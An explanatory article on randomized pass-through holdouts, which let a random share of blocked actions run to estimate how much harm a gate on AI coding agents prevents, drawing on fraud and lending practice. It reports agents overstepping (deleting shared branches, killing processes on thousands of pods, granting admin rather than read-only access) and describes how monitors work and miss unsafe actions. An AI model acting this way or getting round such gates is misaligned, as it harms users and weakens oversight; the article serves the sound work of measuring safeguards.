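# Randomized pass-through holdouts: measuring what blocking an AI agent's actions prevents

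## What is a pass-through holdout, and what question does it answer?

A pass-through holdout is a randomized experiment to find out how much harm a blocking system prevents. Such a system checks proposed actions and stops the ones it classes as dangerous, so its operators normally never learn what those actions would have done. In a holdout, the operators let a small random share of these actions through and record what happens. Some payment companies do this with transactions that their fraud filters would decline. AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by running commands and operating other software) now work behind similar filters, which raise the same question.

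*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository, with copies on both the user's machine and a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Auto mode, an automatic check on the agent's actions, would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic adapted the example from its internal incident log, which includes a real deletion of remote branches after a misread instruction.

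Did the block prevent any harm? Nobody can tell from the block alone. Perhaps the team merged every one of those branches months ago. Perhaps the user did mean the shared copies, and will now have to delete them by hand. Even a mistaken deletion is often repairable, whatever the word "irreversible" suggests, since anyone whose machine still holds the branch can push it back to the server. Or one branch held the only copy of a colleague's week of work. Here are the four possibilities with made-up costs, in hours of staff time:

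| The truth about the branches | Cost if the deletion runs | Cost if the gate blocks it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs them | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| The user meant the shared copies | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| A colleague needs one and has a local copy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| A colleague needs one and has no other copy | 40 | 0.2 | 39.8 |

The log entry is identical in all four rows: one proposed deletion, one denial.

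### Two outcomes for every action

A *gate* is a system that checks each proposed action before it runs and allows or blocks it. A *flagged action* is one that the gate's normal rule would block. To *release* a flagged action is to let it run as part of a holdout, and the *release probability* is the chance that this happens. The deployer (the organization that runs the agent and answers for its actions) sets this probability in advance.

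Write $Y_i(\text{run})$ for the harm that follows if action $i$ runs, and $Y_i(\text{blocked})$ for the harm that follows if the gate blocks it, both in the same unit and over the same stretch of time. *Prevented harm* is the harm that would have occurred without the gate, minus the harm that occurs with it. Over a set of blocked actions that comes to

$$\text{prevented harm}=\sum_{i\ \text{blocked}}\big[\,Y_i(\text{run})-Y_i(\text{blocked})\,\big].$$

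(Adding the differences up like this assumes that one action's outcome does not depend on what the gate did with the others. That is a strong assumption for an agent, whose next action depends on the response to its last one.)

Suppose the gate blocks a hundred deletions: 95 from the first two rows of the table, four from the third, and one from the fourth. Prevented harm is then 95 × (−0.2) + 4 × 0.3 + 39.8, or 22 hours. If the one bad case were another harmless one, the hundred log entries could look the same, but the total would be −18 hours, meaning the gate took more of the team's time than it saved.

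For any single action, only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Once the gate has blocked a deletion, its $Y(\text{run})$ can't be observed, however careful the logging. A holdout instead estimates the average outcome for a group. Each time the gate flags an action, software draws a random number to decide whether to let it run. With a release probability of 2%, about two in a hundred flagged actions run, and the deployer observes what they do. Because only the random draw determines which flagged actions run, the average harm among released actions is an unbiased estimate of the average harm that all the flagged actions would have done if they had all run.

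The estimate applies to the group, not to individual actions such as last Tuesday's deletion, and it does not cover harm from actions that the gate never flagged. The method is also risky because the released actions actually run, and one of them may be the deletion in the fourth row.

### Blocking has costs of its own

$Y(\text{blocked})$ may not be zero, because even though a blocked action can't hurt anyone, blocking it can leave a necessary task undone. *AgentGuard* (2026) describes a set of learned guardrails for a coding agent and compares runs with and without them. Three reviewers examined 300 guarded runs and found that in 55 of them the agent left undone some harmless work that it could have finished.

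*LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a similar result for a gate that checks tool calls against a formally written policy. On τ²-bench, a benchmark for tool-using agents, agents succeeded at 72.7% of tasks with no gate. When the gate refused calls without explanation, success fell to 68.9%. When it explained its refusals, success was 70.9%, and the drop from the rate with no gate was small enough that it could be due to chance.

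The same experiment gives a reason not to count blocks as harms. The gate stopped 1,702 calls across the two guarded arms, while replay found at least 33 forbidden calls that ran and changed something in the unguarded episodes. The comparison isn't strict, since it sets two arms against one and 33 is a minimum, but the gap is wide. One possible reason is that an agent may propose much the same call again after a refusal, which increases the number of blocks without increasing the danger.

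$Y(\text{blocked})$ also includes what the agent does after a block. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *stopping gate*, which ends the agent's run when it blocks an action, from a *retry gate*, which blocks the action but lets the agent try something else. With a retry gate, the second attempt may be safer than the first, or it may reach the same end by another command, in which case the block prevented nothing.

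### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is a retry gate with a limit on retries. Anthropic built it because Claude Code users had stopped reading the permission prompts it replaces, and accepted 93% of them. Since August 2026, it has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans.

Proposed actions fall into three tiers. The first contains tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. These run unchecked. The second contains edits to files inside the project directory, which also run unchecked because the user can review them through version control. The third contains everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and any file operation outside the project. In this tier, a classifier, which is a second language model, decides whether each action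 may run.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning, and the second verdict is final. The material consists of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

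In the branch example, the classifier receives the request and the delete command but not the list of branches the agent had, so it has little evidence about whether anyone still needs them. It mainly checks whether the user authorized the deletion. That is a sensible check for a gate, but it doesn't measure how much harm the deletion would have done, because deleting dead branches without authorization harms nobody, while a deletion the user authorized can still destroy work that people need.

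After a denial, Claude is instructed to look for a safer path and not to route around the block. Three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, end the automatic arrangement and bring the user back in. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, adds that any allowed action resets the count of three, while the count of 20 continues through the session. In March, runs with no user present ended at the limit. As of the September documentation, the action does not run and Claude keeps working. This changes $Y(\text{blocked})$ for unattended runs, so a measurement of prevented harm from the spring may not hold in the autumn.

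### What the error rates leave open

The March post also gave error rates. Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' work, and the full two-stage process wrongly blocked 0.4%. To measure how often the classifier wrongly allowed actions, the company collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. An employee had refused each one at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier let 17% of these through, or about nine. Because the sample is so small, this estimate is imprecise, with a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

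Even if both rates are exactly right, they don't determine how many blocks are correct. That also depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous, which can't be estimated from 52 hand-picked cases. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 calls produce about eight correct blocks and 40 mistaken ones. If one call in 100 is dangerous, the number of correct blocks rises to 83, while the number of mistaken ones stays at about 40.

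"Correct" here means only that the gate blocked an action someone had labelled out of bounds. Where an employee had refused the action, it never ran, so the label can't be based on actual damage. A stray deletion of dead branches and the loss of a production database count equally in the rates, which also don't cover what Claude did after the denial.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in isolated containers, across four task families that included branch cleanup. They judged each action by a mechanical rule that specified which targets the user had authorized. Auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions overall. They caution that this rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because their test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side on purpose.

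The branch results are better evidence about prevented harm than the headline result. On those 32 requests, auto mode blocked seven actions, five of them unsafe, but the agent safely completed 25.0% of the requests both with auto mode and with no permission check at all. The five correct blocks may still have prevented some harm that this score missed. Another 17 unsafe branch actions got past the gate, and a score for whole tasks may not change when only one of several deletions is stopped.

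Anthropic has at times treated a blocked action as a prevented harm. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists three "incidents" that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, Claude attempted to kill processes across about two thousand pods (units of work on a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In that case $Y(\text{run})$ was almost certainly large. In another, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. That block looks just as impressive, but whether the role would have hurt anyone depends on who later used or stole it, and on most such occasions probably nothing would have happened.

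### Auto-review, and the search for a holdout

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar gate for its coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a confined area where it can act without asking. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, for example to reach the network or edit files there, a separate reviewer agent approves or denies the request in place of the user. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer gets relevant tool outputs along with the conversation and can run its own read-only checks. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Three consecutive denials, or ten within the last 50 reviews, interrupt the turn.

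Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer denied seven. Codex then continued by a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to estimate how many the reviewer catches, so the team used synthetic cases, in which it caught 90.3% of overeager actions. In production, OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, approval and rejection rates, added delay, user overrides and commands that often come up for review, but the paper lists no measure of what the denied actions would have done.

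The overrides come closest to a holdout. Codex users can approve a denied action for one retry, though the reviewer may still refuse it, and Claude Code users can retry a denied action with manual approval. Each successful retry reveals a $Y(\text{run})$. But people presumably override the blocks they believe are mistaken, so the actions that run this way are likely to be safer than flagged actions in general. A holdout avoids this selection bias by choosing at random which flagged actions run.

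Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a third developer, report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the gate in their coding product blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. They tested the gate on 6,122 labelled actions from internal sessions and on synthetic cases, and do not mention releasing blocked actions at random. Anthropic's August evidence, a study with 1,053 paid testers and a comparison of production sessions, did not involve such releases.

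A search on 4 December 2026, with one query of the open web and one of a preprint archive, found no agent developer that has publicly reported a pass-through holdout. Two queries are too few to conclude that none exists, and a company could be running one without publishing it.

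## How do payment-fraud systems use random releases?

Payment companies have had a design for such a holdout since at least October 2010, when three inventors filed the provisional application for a patent now assigned to Visa. Li, Brocoum and Bayer (2014), in *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation*, start from an ordinary fraud system, which declines any payment that meets the conditions of a rule. A rule might cover orders from a particular country, or payments that take an account over its daily spending limit. They add a *control group* of randomly chosen payments that the system approves even if the rules indicate fraud. (A patent describes a method without showing that anyone uses it, so this is no proof that Visa runs a control group today.)

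### Testing fraud rules on a control group

In one version, a computer gives each incoming payment a random whole number from 1 to 100, draws a second number, and puts the payment in the control group if the two match, so every payment has a 1% chance of being chosen. Unsuspicious payments would have gone through anyway, so the draw only changes what happens to the 1% of flagged payments that are now let through.

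The system still checks each control-group payment against every rule, without acting on the result, and then waits for chargebacks. A chargeback is a refund forced on the merchant after the cardholder tells the bank that they never made the payment. A rule's *hit rate* is the number of control-group payments it would have declined, and its *positive hit rate* is the number of those that turned out to be fraudulent. Dividing the second count by the first gives the rule's *precision*, the share of its declines that would have been correct.

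Li and colleagues give the example of an active rule with 24 hits, six of them frauds. The ratio is 0.25, below a cut-off of 0.30, so the system switches the rule off. Another rule, not yet in force, has ten hits and eight frauds. Its ratio of 0.8 is above a cut-off of 0.75, so the system switches it on. The numbers are presumably just illustrative, since six frauds in 24 payments are compatible with a true share from about 12% to 45%.

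The control group matters most for testing an active rule. An inactive rule can mostly be tested without one, because the payments it would decline go through anyway unless another rule stops them.

Before the draw, the system removes any payment that involves a known fraudulent card number, internet address, phone number, billing address or device. Otherwise, a known fraudster could profit whenever one of their payments landed in the control group. One version also removes people who had another payment declined recently, for instance within the last three days.

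These exclusions cost little, but they limit what the control group can measure. One of the patent's example rules declines everything a person attempts for three days after a declined payment. If the control group leaves out everyone with a decline in the last three days, that rule never applies to anyone in the group, so the company can't learn how many of the people the rule blocks are honest customers.

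### How a fraud model spoils the next one's training data

A further problem is that a model's blocks change the payment data its successor will learn from. Michael Manapat of Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, gave two talks titled *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*. He set out the problem in 2015 and explained Stripe's solution in detail in 2018.

The 2018 talk follows a fraud model over two years. At the end of 2013, a team trains the model on payments from January to September and tests it on payments from October. It leaves out later payments because a cardholder may take a week or two months to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment, so Manapat allows about 60 days for disputes to arrive. The model gives each payment a score of up to 100, and the team starts blocking payments that score above 50. A year later, the team repeats the procedure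 with the same features and type of model. The new model looks much worse on the October data, and then does worse in production.

Throughout 2014 the first model was blocking payments, and nobody disputes a payment that never went through. The second model therefore had far fewer frauds to learn from, and these were disproportionately the ones the first model was bad at catching. He accepts that fraudsters also adapt, but doesn't think that explains such a large drop.

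Suppose a lot of fraud comes through anonymizing proxies (services that hide a buyer's location) and the first model blocks nearly all of it. The proxy payments left in next year's data are those the model classified as safe, and most of them are honest. A new model trained on those payments will learn that proxies are harmless. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk from Stripe, Senthil Nathan says that new models "forget" how to detect the blocked fraud.

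Recording every blocked payment as a fraud can make a model's mistakes both more frequent and harder to detect. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) describe the practice as common in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* and tested it on data from more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained a series of models, labelling each earlier model's blocks as confirmed frauds, and set each model to flag 5% of honest applicants by mistake. The models met that target according to the labels the bank would have had, but the true error rate for older applicants rose from 8% in the first round to 30% in the last. Each honest applicant whom one model blocked became an example of fraud for the next, which then blocked more people like them.

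### Stripe's random releases

The simplest remedy in the 2018 talk is to let through a random 5% of the payments that score above 50. Manapat illustrates it with numbers that he calls fake:

| Score | Payments | Outcomes observed | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the estimated precision is 0.80. *Recall*, the share of all fraud that the model flags, takes one more step. Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones, so the 4,000 observed frauds imply about 80,000 among all the payments above 50. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through as usual:

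$$\text{recall}=\frac{4{,}000\times 20}{4{,}000\times 20+10{,}000}=\frac{80{,}000}{90{,}000}\approx 0.89.$$

Without the releases, the company would know only that it had blocked 100,000 payments and missed 10,000 frauds. Recall could be anything from 0, if every block was a mistake, to 0.91, if every block was correct. The company can also use the releases to estimate that about 20,000 of the flagged payments were honest.

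The 5,000 releases would let through 4,000 frauds that the model would otherwise have stopped. At $100 each, those frauds would cost $400,000. He imagines a risk team that is willing to lose $10,000 a month to fraud it deliberately lets through, which covers only 100 frauds. If the million payments represent one month, the team could afford about 125 releases, still enough to estimate precision to within about seven percentage points.

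### The falling release curve

A flat 5% release rate also uses the budget inefficiently. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so releasing it costs nearly its full value and the company learns little. The model's predictions are much less certain near the threshold. If a $100 payment has a 30% chance of being fraudulent, releasing it costs $30 on average, compared with $99 if the chance is 99%. The same budget therefore covers more than three times as many releases near the threshold. Those are also the payments that a small change in the threshold would affect.

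Manapat therefore lowers the release probability as the score rises. Many payments go through at 51, fewer at 60, fewer still at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. For each payment, the software logs the score, the release probability, the original decision and what it actually did. In the analysis, each payment that went through then counts as one divided by its release probability. He shows this with a log in which only four payments went through:

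| Score | Release probability | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraudulent |

With the threshold at 50, the model flags nine units of weight, five of them fraudulent, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. It catches five of the six units of fraud, for a recall of 0.83. If the company raised the threshold to 62, the model would let the legitimate payment through and still block the fraud at 65, so precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay the same. Four payments are far too few to base a decision on, but with millions of rows the company can test any number of thresholds and new models on one log, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that ran.

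Random releases are particularly useful for judging a looser policy. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* documentation describes a simulation that shows merchants how a fraud control would have affected their past payments. Past records can be enough to judge a stricter setting, because the payments it would newly block went through at the time. Judging a looser setting requires knowing how the blocked payments would have turned out.

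The falling curve has two problems. When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates jumped around. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the estimate moves when that one payment enters or leaves the window. The curve also provides the least information where the model is most confident. If the model wrongly gives a group of honest customers a score of 98, it may take a very long time to discover the mistake from the releases.

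Repeated attempts are also a problem, because a fraudster whose card is declined will often try it again, perhaps ten times in a row. If each attempt gets a separate 5% draw, the chance that at least one of the ten goes through is about 40%. The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent of each other, and they are not. Manapat's solution is to draw once for the whole payment session and allow or block everything in it. The Visa patent limits the same risk by excluding recently declined payers.

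### What Stripe says about the practice now

Stripe still discloses something that looks like this method. As of November 2026, it tells merchants on its documentation page *Transaction risk prevention* that it modifies the reported risk score "for a small subset of payments" to measure its models and collect data for new ones. By default, Stripe blocks payments that score 75 or more, so reporting a 90 as a 40 would release the payment. Stripe presumably releases payments this way, but the page doesn't mention random releases, the share of payments affected, or whether Stripe moves scores up as well as down.

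Other descriptions are vaguer. ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*, a 2026 newsletter article based on Stripe's public material, refers only to "proprietary techniques" for estimating what would have happened to blocked payments. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineering post from around 2023, reports that the company's fraud product, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. To calculate that figure, Stripe has to work out which blocked payments were legitimate, and the post doesn't explain how it did so.

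The same question applies to the $110 billion in fraud that Stripe advertises Radar blocked in 2025, in *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, alongside an annual payment volume of over $1.9 trillion. If the $110 billion is the total value of blocked payments, it includes honest purchases and repeated attempts. A count of an agent's blocked actions has a similar problem. An estimate based on releases could remove the honest purchases, and one based on whole sessions could also account for the repeated attempts.

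### Loans approved at random

Lenders have the same problem, because they never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% were behind on their payments for at least three consecutive months, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

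The 66% describes all applicants, not just the rejected ones. Monedo had accepted between 20% and 40% of applications in the past. If the two groups are otherwise comparable, roughly 73% to 84% of the applicants it rejected would have defaulted. So the lender was right about most of them, but about a fifth would have repaid. This fits the paper's finding that treating every rejected applicant as a defaulter produced the worst of the ten scoring models compared.

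Testing a model only on accepted applicants can be badly misleading. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the default rate among the people a model would approve. They got 1.4% using accepted applicants and 21% using a representative sample. With the Monedo data, they measured how well a model ranked applicants by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's true score was about 0.80, and estimates based on accepted applicants were typically off by 0.12.

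They then tried to correct the estimate without using the random approvals. Giving more weight to accepted applicants who resembled the wider population didn't help, and the typical error was 0.13. Filling in the missing outcomes reduced the typical error to 0.01. This method drew a simulated outcome for each rejected applicant using the default probability from an earlier scoring model, calculated the score, and averaged over many repetitions. They needed the random approvals to learn which correction worked. A lender with one such sample may therefore be able to rely on a cheaper method for a while, as long as its applicants don't change too much.

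Such samples are rare, and the paper names only a few earlier studies that had anything similar. One likely reason is the cost. About 1,300 of the 1,967 random loans went bad. If each was for $375, the average the researchers assume in a separate profit calculation, and no defaulter repaid anything, the lender would have lost about $490,000 in principal. The real cost of the experiment was lower, because some of those applicants would have received loans anyway and some defaulters probably repaid part of the money. But random lending also leaves borrowers who can't repay in debt, even if the lender is willing to take a loss.

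### Why payments can bear it, and who pays

A company can plan for the damage from releasing a suspicious payment because it knows the amount before it randomly decides whether to release it. Fees and harm to its reputation add to the loss, but a $100 fraud doesn't normally turn into a $1 million one. The company can therefore set a monthly loss budget, choose release probabilities that keep the expected loss within it, and stop releasing payments if actual losses run too high.

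The cardholder can also get the money back by noticing the payment and disputing it. This is a nuisance, but the dispute system exists whether or not anyone runs a holdout. It also produces the data, since the company learns from each dispute that a particular payment was probably fraudulent. The label isn't perfect, and Senthil Nathan points out that a merchant may regard a payment as fraud even though it never turns out to be fraudulent. Still, a chargeback is a clear, dated event tied to a single payment, and nobody has to investigate what the payment did to get it.

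Payment volume matters because fraud is rare, at about one in 1,000 payments according to Stripe. A million payments would contain around 1,000 fraudulent ones, far fewer than the 90,000 in the made-up example. A small shop could run a holdout for years and learn very little, but a processor can combine releases from many merchants while keeping the risk to each one low.

The merchant often bears the loss. In the fraud Manapat describes, the cardholder disputes the payment and the processor takes the money back, but the shop has already shipped the television. Manapat's $10,000 budget belongs to the processor's risk team, but Stripe tells merchants that they are "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, including those that turn out to be fraudulent, and its page makes no exception for payments whose scores Stripe modified. Stripe may reimburse merchants under some other arrangement.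 If it doesn't, they pay for the fraud that the experiment lets through.

The harm from releasing a fraudulent payment depends on the business. ByteByteGo gives the example of a food delivery company that makes $2 on an order, where one fraud can wipe out the profit from nearly 19 good orders. Some releases make the merchant money because the customer is honest. In the made-up example, the filter would have turned away honest customers in 1,000 of the 5,000 released payments. Merchants also benefit later if the data improve the fraud model.

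Stripe discloses in its documentation that it modifies some scores, but doesn't explain there how merchants can identify the affected payments. This could matter to a shop whose staff check the score before shipping an expensive camera, because a low score may be part of the experiment. Merchants can ask support to opt out of Radar, but the page doesn't mention a way to keep Radar and opt out of only the modified scores.

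## How is prevented harm calculated from the released actions?

Manapat's rule counts each released payment as one divided by its release probability. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) introduced this rule for surveys in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. It works the same way for an agent's actions.

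Take an invented deployer whose gate gives every proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. In one quarter the gate flags 12,000 actions. The deployer releases the riskier ones less often:

| Group | Score | Flagged | Release probability | Released | Harmful when released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 to 80 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 500 | 25 |
| B | Above 80 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 | 8 |

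To begin with, every harmful action counts as one unit of harm, and a blocked action does no harm at all.

### Weighting each release

By this rule, each release in group A has a *weight* of 20, and each release in group B a weight of 100. The estimate is therefore 25 × 20 + 8 × 100 = 1,300 harmful actions among the 12,000.

Of those, 33 happened because the holdout let them run. The gate prevented the other 1,267 or so, and would have prevented about 1,300 without a holdout.

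In symbols, let $y_i$ be the harm that action $i$ does if it runs (the earlier $Y_i(\text{run})$), let $p_i$ be its release probability, and let $D_i$ be 1 if the software releases it and 0 if not. The estimate of total harm is

$$\hat H=\sum_{i\ \text{released}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}=\sum_{i\ \text{flagged}}\frac{D_i\,y_i}{p_i}.$$

The second form shows why the estimate is unbiased. Only $D_i$ is random, and its average value is $p_i$, so the average of each term is $p_i\,y_i/p_i=y_i$. These averages add up to the true total. For instance, a harmful action in group A adds 20 to the estimate with probability 1/20 and otherwise adds nothing, so it adds 1 on average.

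The proof requires every $p_i$ to be above zero and each logged $p_i$ to be the probability the software actually used. It holds even if the gate's scores are poor, and it doesn't assume that harm follows any particular pattern.

If blocking has costs, the deployer can estimate them in the same way from the actions that stayed blocked, each of which had a probability of $1-p_i$ of staying blocked:

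$$\widehat{\text{prevented harm}}=\sum_{i\ \text{released}}\frac{Y_i(\text{run})}{p_i}-\sum_{i\ \text{blocked}}\frac{Y_i(\text{blocked})}{1-p_i}.$$

If each block wastes 0.2 hours, the second sum is 0.2 × (9,500/0.95 + 1,980/0.99), or 2,400 hours. This estimate is precise because nearly every flagged action stays blocked and the weights are barely above 1. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the first sum.

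To see how much, start with one action. Its term is $y_i/p_i$ with probability $p_i$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is $y_i^2(1-p_i)/p_i$. For a harmful action in group A that is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and for one in group B it is 0.99/0.01 = 99. If the draws are independent, the variances add up:

$$500\times 19+800\times 99=9{,}500+79{,}200=88{,}700.$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 298. Group B contains a sixth of the flagged actions but contributes 89% of the variance. A rough 95% interval (two standard errors either side) runs from about 700 to 1,900 harmful actions, which is wide given that the holdout let 33 harmful actions happen. Stripe's 90-day metrics fluctuated for the same reason, with a weight of 10,000 instead of 100.

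Manapat calculates error bars with the *bootstrap*. The analyst draws rows from the log at random, with replacement, until the new log is as long as the old one, then recalculates the estimate. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the spread of the results approximates the sampling error. The bootstrap is convenient for ratios like precision, whose variance has no such simple formula. Both the formula and the bootstrap treat the draws as independent, which they aren't if an agent attempts the same thing several times.

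### Using the known group sizes

The simple estimate doesn't use the total number of actions in each group, which the deployer knows from the log. Suppose the random draw had released 25 actions from group B instead of 20, and 40% of them were harmful as before. The ten harmful releases would give an estimate of 1,000 for group B instead of 800, even though the agent had not changed. The estimate rises because 25 releases with a weight of 100 imply a group of 2,500 actions, while group B has only 2,000.

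Dividing by the sum of the weights removes this error. The *self-normalized* estimate of the harm per flagged action is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{released}}y_i/p_i}{\sum_{\text{released}}1/p_i},$$

and multiplying it by the number of flagged actions gives the total. In the example, the weights add up to 500 × 20 + 20 × 100 = 12,000, exactly the number flagged, so the estimate is still 1,300. Its standard error is lower, at about 272.

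Doing this separately for each group is better still. Group A's harm rate is 25/500, or 5%, and group B's is 8/20, or 40%. With $N_g$ flagged actions in group $g$, $n_g$ releases and an observed harm rate of $\hat h_g$, the variance is approximately

$$\sum_g N_g^2\left(1-\frac{n_g}{N_g}\right)\frac{\hat h_g(1-\hat h_g)}{n_g}=9{,}025+47{,}520=56{,}545.$$

The standard error falls from 298 to about 238, a reduction of one-fifth, with no extra releases. Most of the reduction comes from group B, where the harm rate is so high that much of the uncertainty in the simple estimate came from chance variation in the number of actions released.

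Self-normalizing makes the denominator random too, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, by London, Buchholz and colleagues, tested two such estimators for ranking systems at Amazon Music. In experiments on synthetic data, these estimators could be more accurate than other weighted estimators because they controlled the variance while adding very little bias.

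Normalizing matters more when the deployer uses the log to search for a new rule. A search through many candidates can pick a rule that looks good only because its weights happen to add up to too much or too little, a problem Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) call propensity overfitting in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. A self-normalized estimate removes that rule's advantage.

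### Adding a prediction of harm

A deployer can often predict something about a blocked action without running it. For the branch deletion, a script could check whether the main line of code already contains each branch. The *direct method* adds up such predictions without weights, so its estimate is only as accurate as the predictions.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, combine the two approaches. With $m_i$ as the predicted harm of action $i$, their estimator becomes

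$$\hat H_{\text{DR}}=\sum_{i\ \text{flagged}}m_i+\sum_{i\ \text{released}}\frac{y_i-m_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum adds up the predicted harm of every flagged action. The second corrects that total using the prediction errors on the released actions, weighted as before. Dudík and colleagues call the estimator *doubly robust* because it is unbiased if either the predictions or the release probabilities are right.

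Suppose a crude model predicts a 5% chance of harm for every flagged action. The direct method then estimates 12,000 × 0.05 = 600 harmful actions, less than half the correct number. The doubly robust method corrects this estimate using the released actions. Group A needs no correction because 25 of its 500 releases were harmful, as predicted. In group B, the model predicted one harmful release but there were eight, so the correction is (8 − 1)/0.01 = 700. This brings the total back to 1,300.

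If the model instead predicts each group's own rate, 5% and 40%, the standard error is 238, the same as before, because the calculation with known group sizes is the special case in which the prediction is the group average. Better predictions reduce the error further. Suppose a model can split group B into 1,000 actions with a 70% chance of harm and 1,000 with a 10% chance, and the released actions match these rates, with seven of ten harmful in the first half and one of ten in the second. The standard error then drops to about 197.

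In a holdout the probabilities should be right by design, so a poor model can't bias the result. It can increase the variance, though, if its errors are larger than the harms, as they would be if it predicted harm with certainty for every action in group A. Dudík and colleagues also assume that the analyst builds the model from separate data, for example by splitting the log in two. If the model was fitted to the releases, its errors on them will look too small.

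The second kind of protection is still useful because logs can be wrong. Dudík and colleagues note that the probabilities are rarely known perfectly in complex systems such as web search. If another filter downstream re-blocks half of the released actions in group B, the true release probability is 0.005 but the log still records 0.01. The simple estimate for that group will then be about half what it should be. An accurate predictor reduces this error. The error can't be seen from the formula, but a deployer can check for it by comparing the number of releases with the number expected. If 10 actions were released when the logged probabilities predict 20, those probabilities may be wrong.

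### Judging a different threshold

The same log can also be used to estimate how a different gate would have performed. This is *off-policy estimation*, which uses data gathered under one decision rule to evaluate another. If the new gate would let action $i$ run with probability $q_i$, the estimated harm under that gate is the sum of $q_i\,y_i/p_i$ over every action that ran.

A looser gate could block only scores above 80. All of group A would then run, including about 500 harmful actions (standard error 95). The gate would no longer mistakenly block the group's other 9,500 actions. If each mistaken block wastes 0.2 hours, this saves 1,900 hours, so the looser gate is worthwhile if the average harmful action in group A causes a loss of less than 3.8 hours. Given the sampling error, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 2.7 to 6.3 hours.

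A stricter gate with a threshold of 40 would newly block only actions that the current gate always allows (release probability 1). Suppose there were 30,000 of these and 60 did harm. The stricter gate would have prevented those 60 and interrupted 29,940 harmless actions. This count has no sampling error, provided the deployer checks the outcomes of ordinary actions as carefully as those of releases.

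Estimates get less precise as the questions get narrower. For example, a threshold of 90 would split group B, which has only 20 releases. If ten of those releases scored below 90 and two of the ten were harmful, the looser gate would allow about 200 more harmful actions from group B, with a standard error of 141.

Léon Bottou and co-authors tested this method on a much larger scale in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). This is presumably the advertising paper from Microsoft and Facebook that Manapat credits with inspiring Stripe's method. On the Bing search engine, a cut-off called a reserve determines which advertisements appear in the main column and which move to the sidebar. For five weeks, Bing multiplied these reserves by a random number on each page, usually between about 0.5 and 1.7. Bottou and his co-authors used the resulting 22 million pages to estimate how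 many advertisements and clicks, and how much revenue, other reserves would have produced per page.

Bing also ran a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and the measurements closely matched the estimates. In a third group, which had no randomization, clicks and revenue did not differ significantly from those on the randomized pages. These results are good evidence that the method works in a live system. But Bing had millions of observations on either side of the reserves it wanted to assess, and a bad random draw could at worst put the wrong advertisements on a page.

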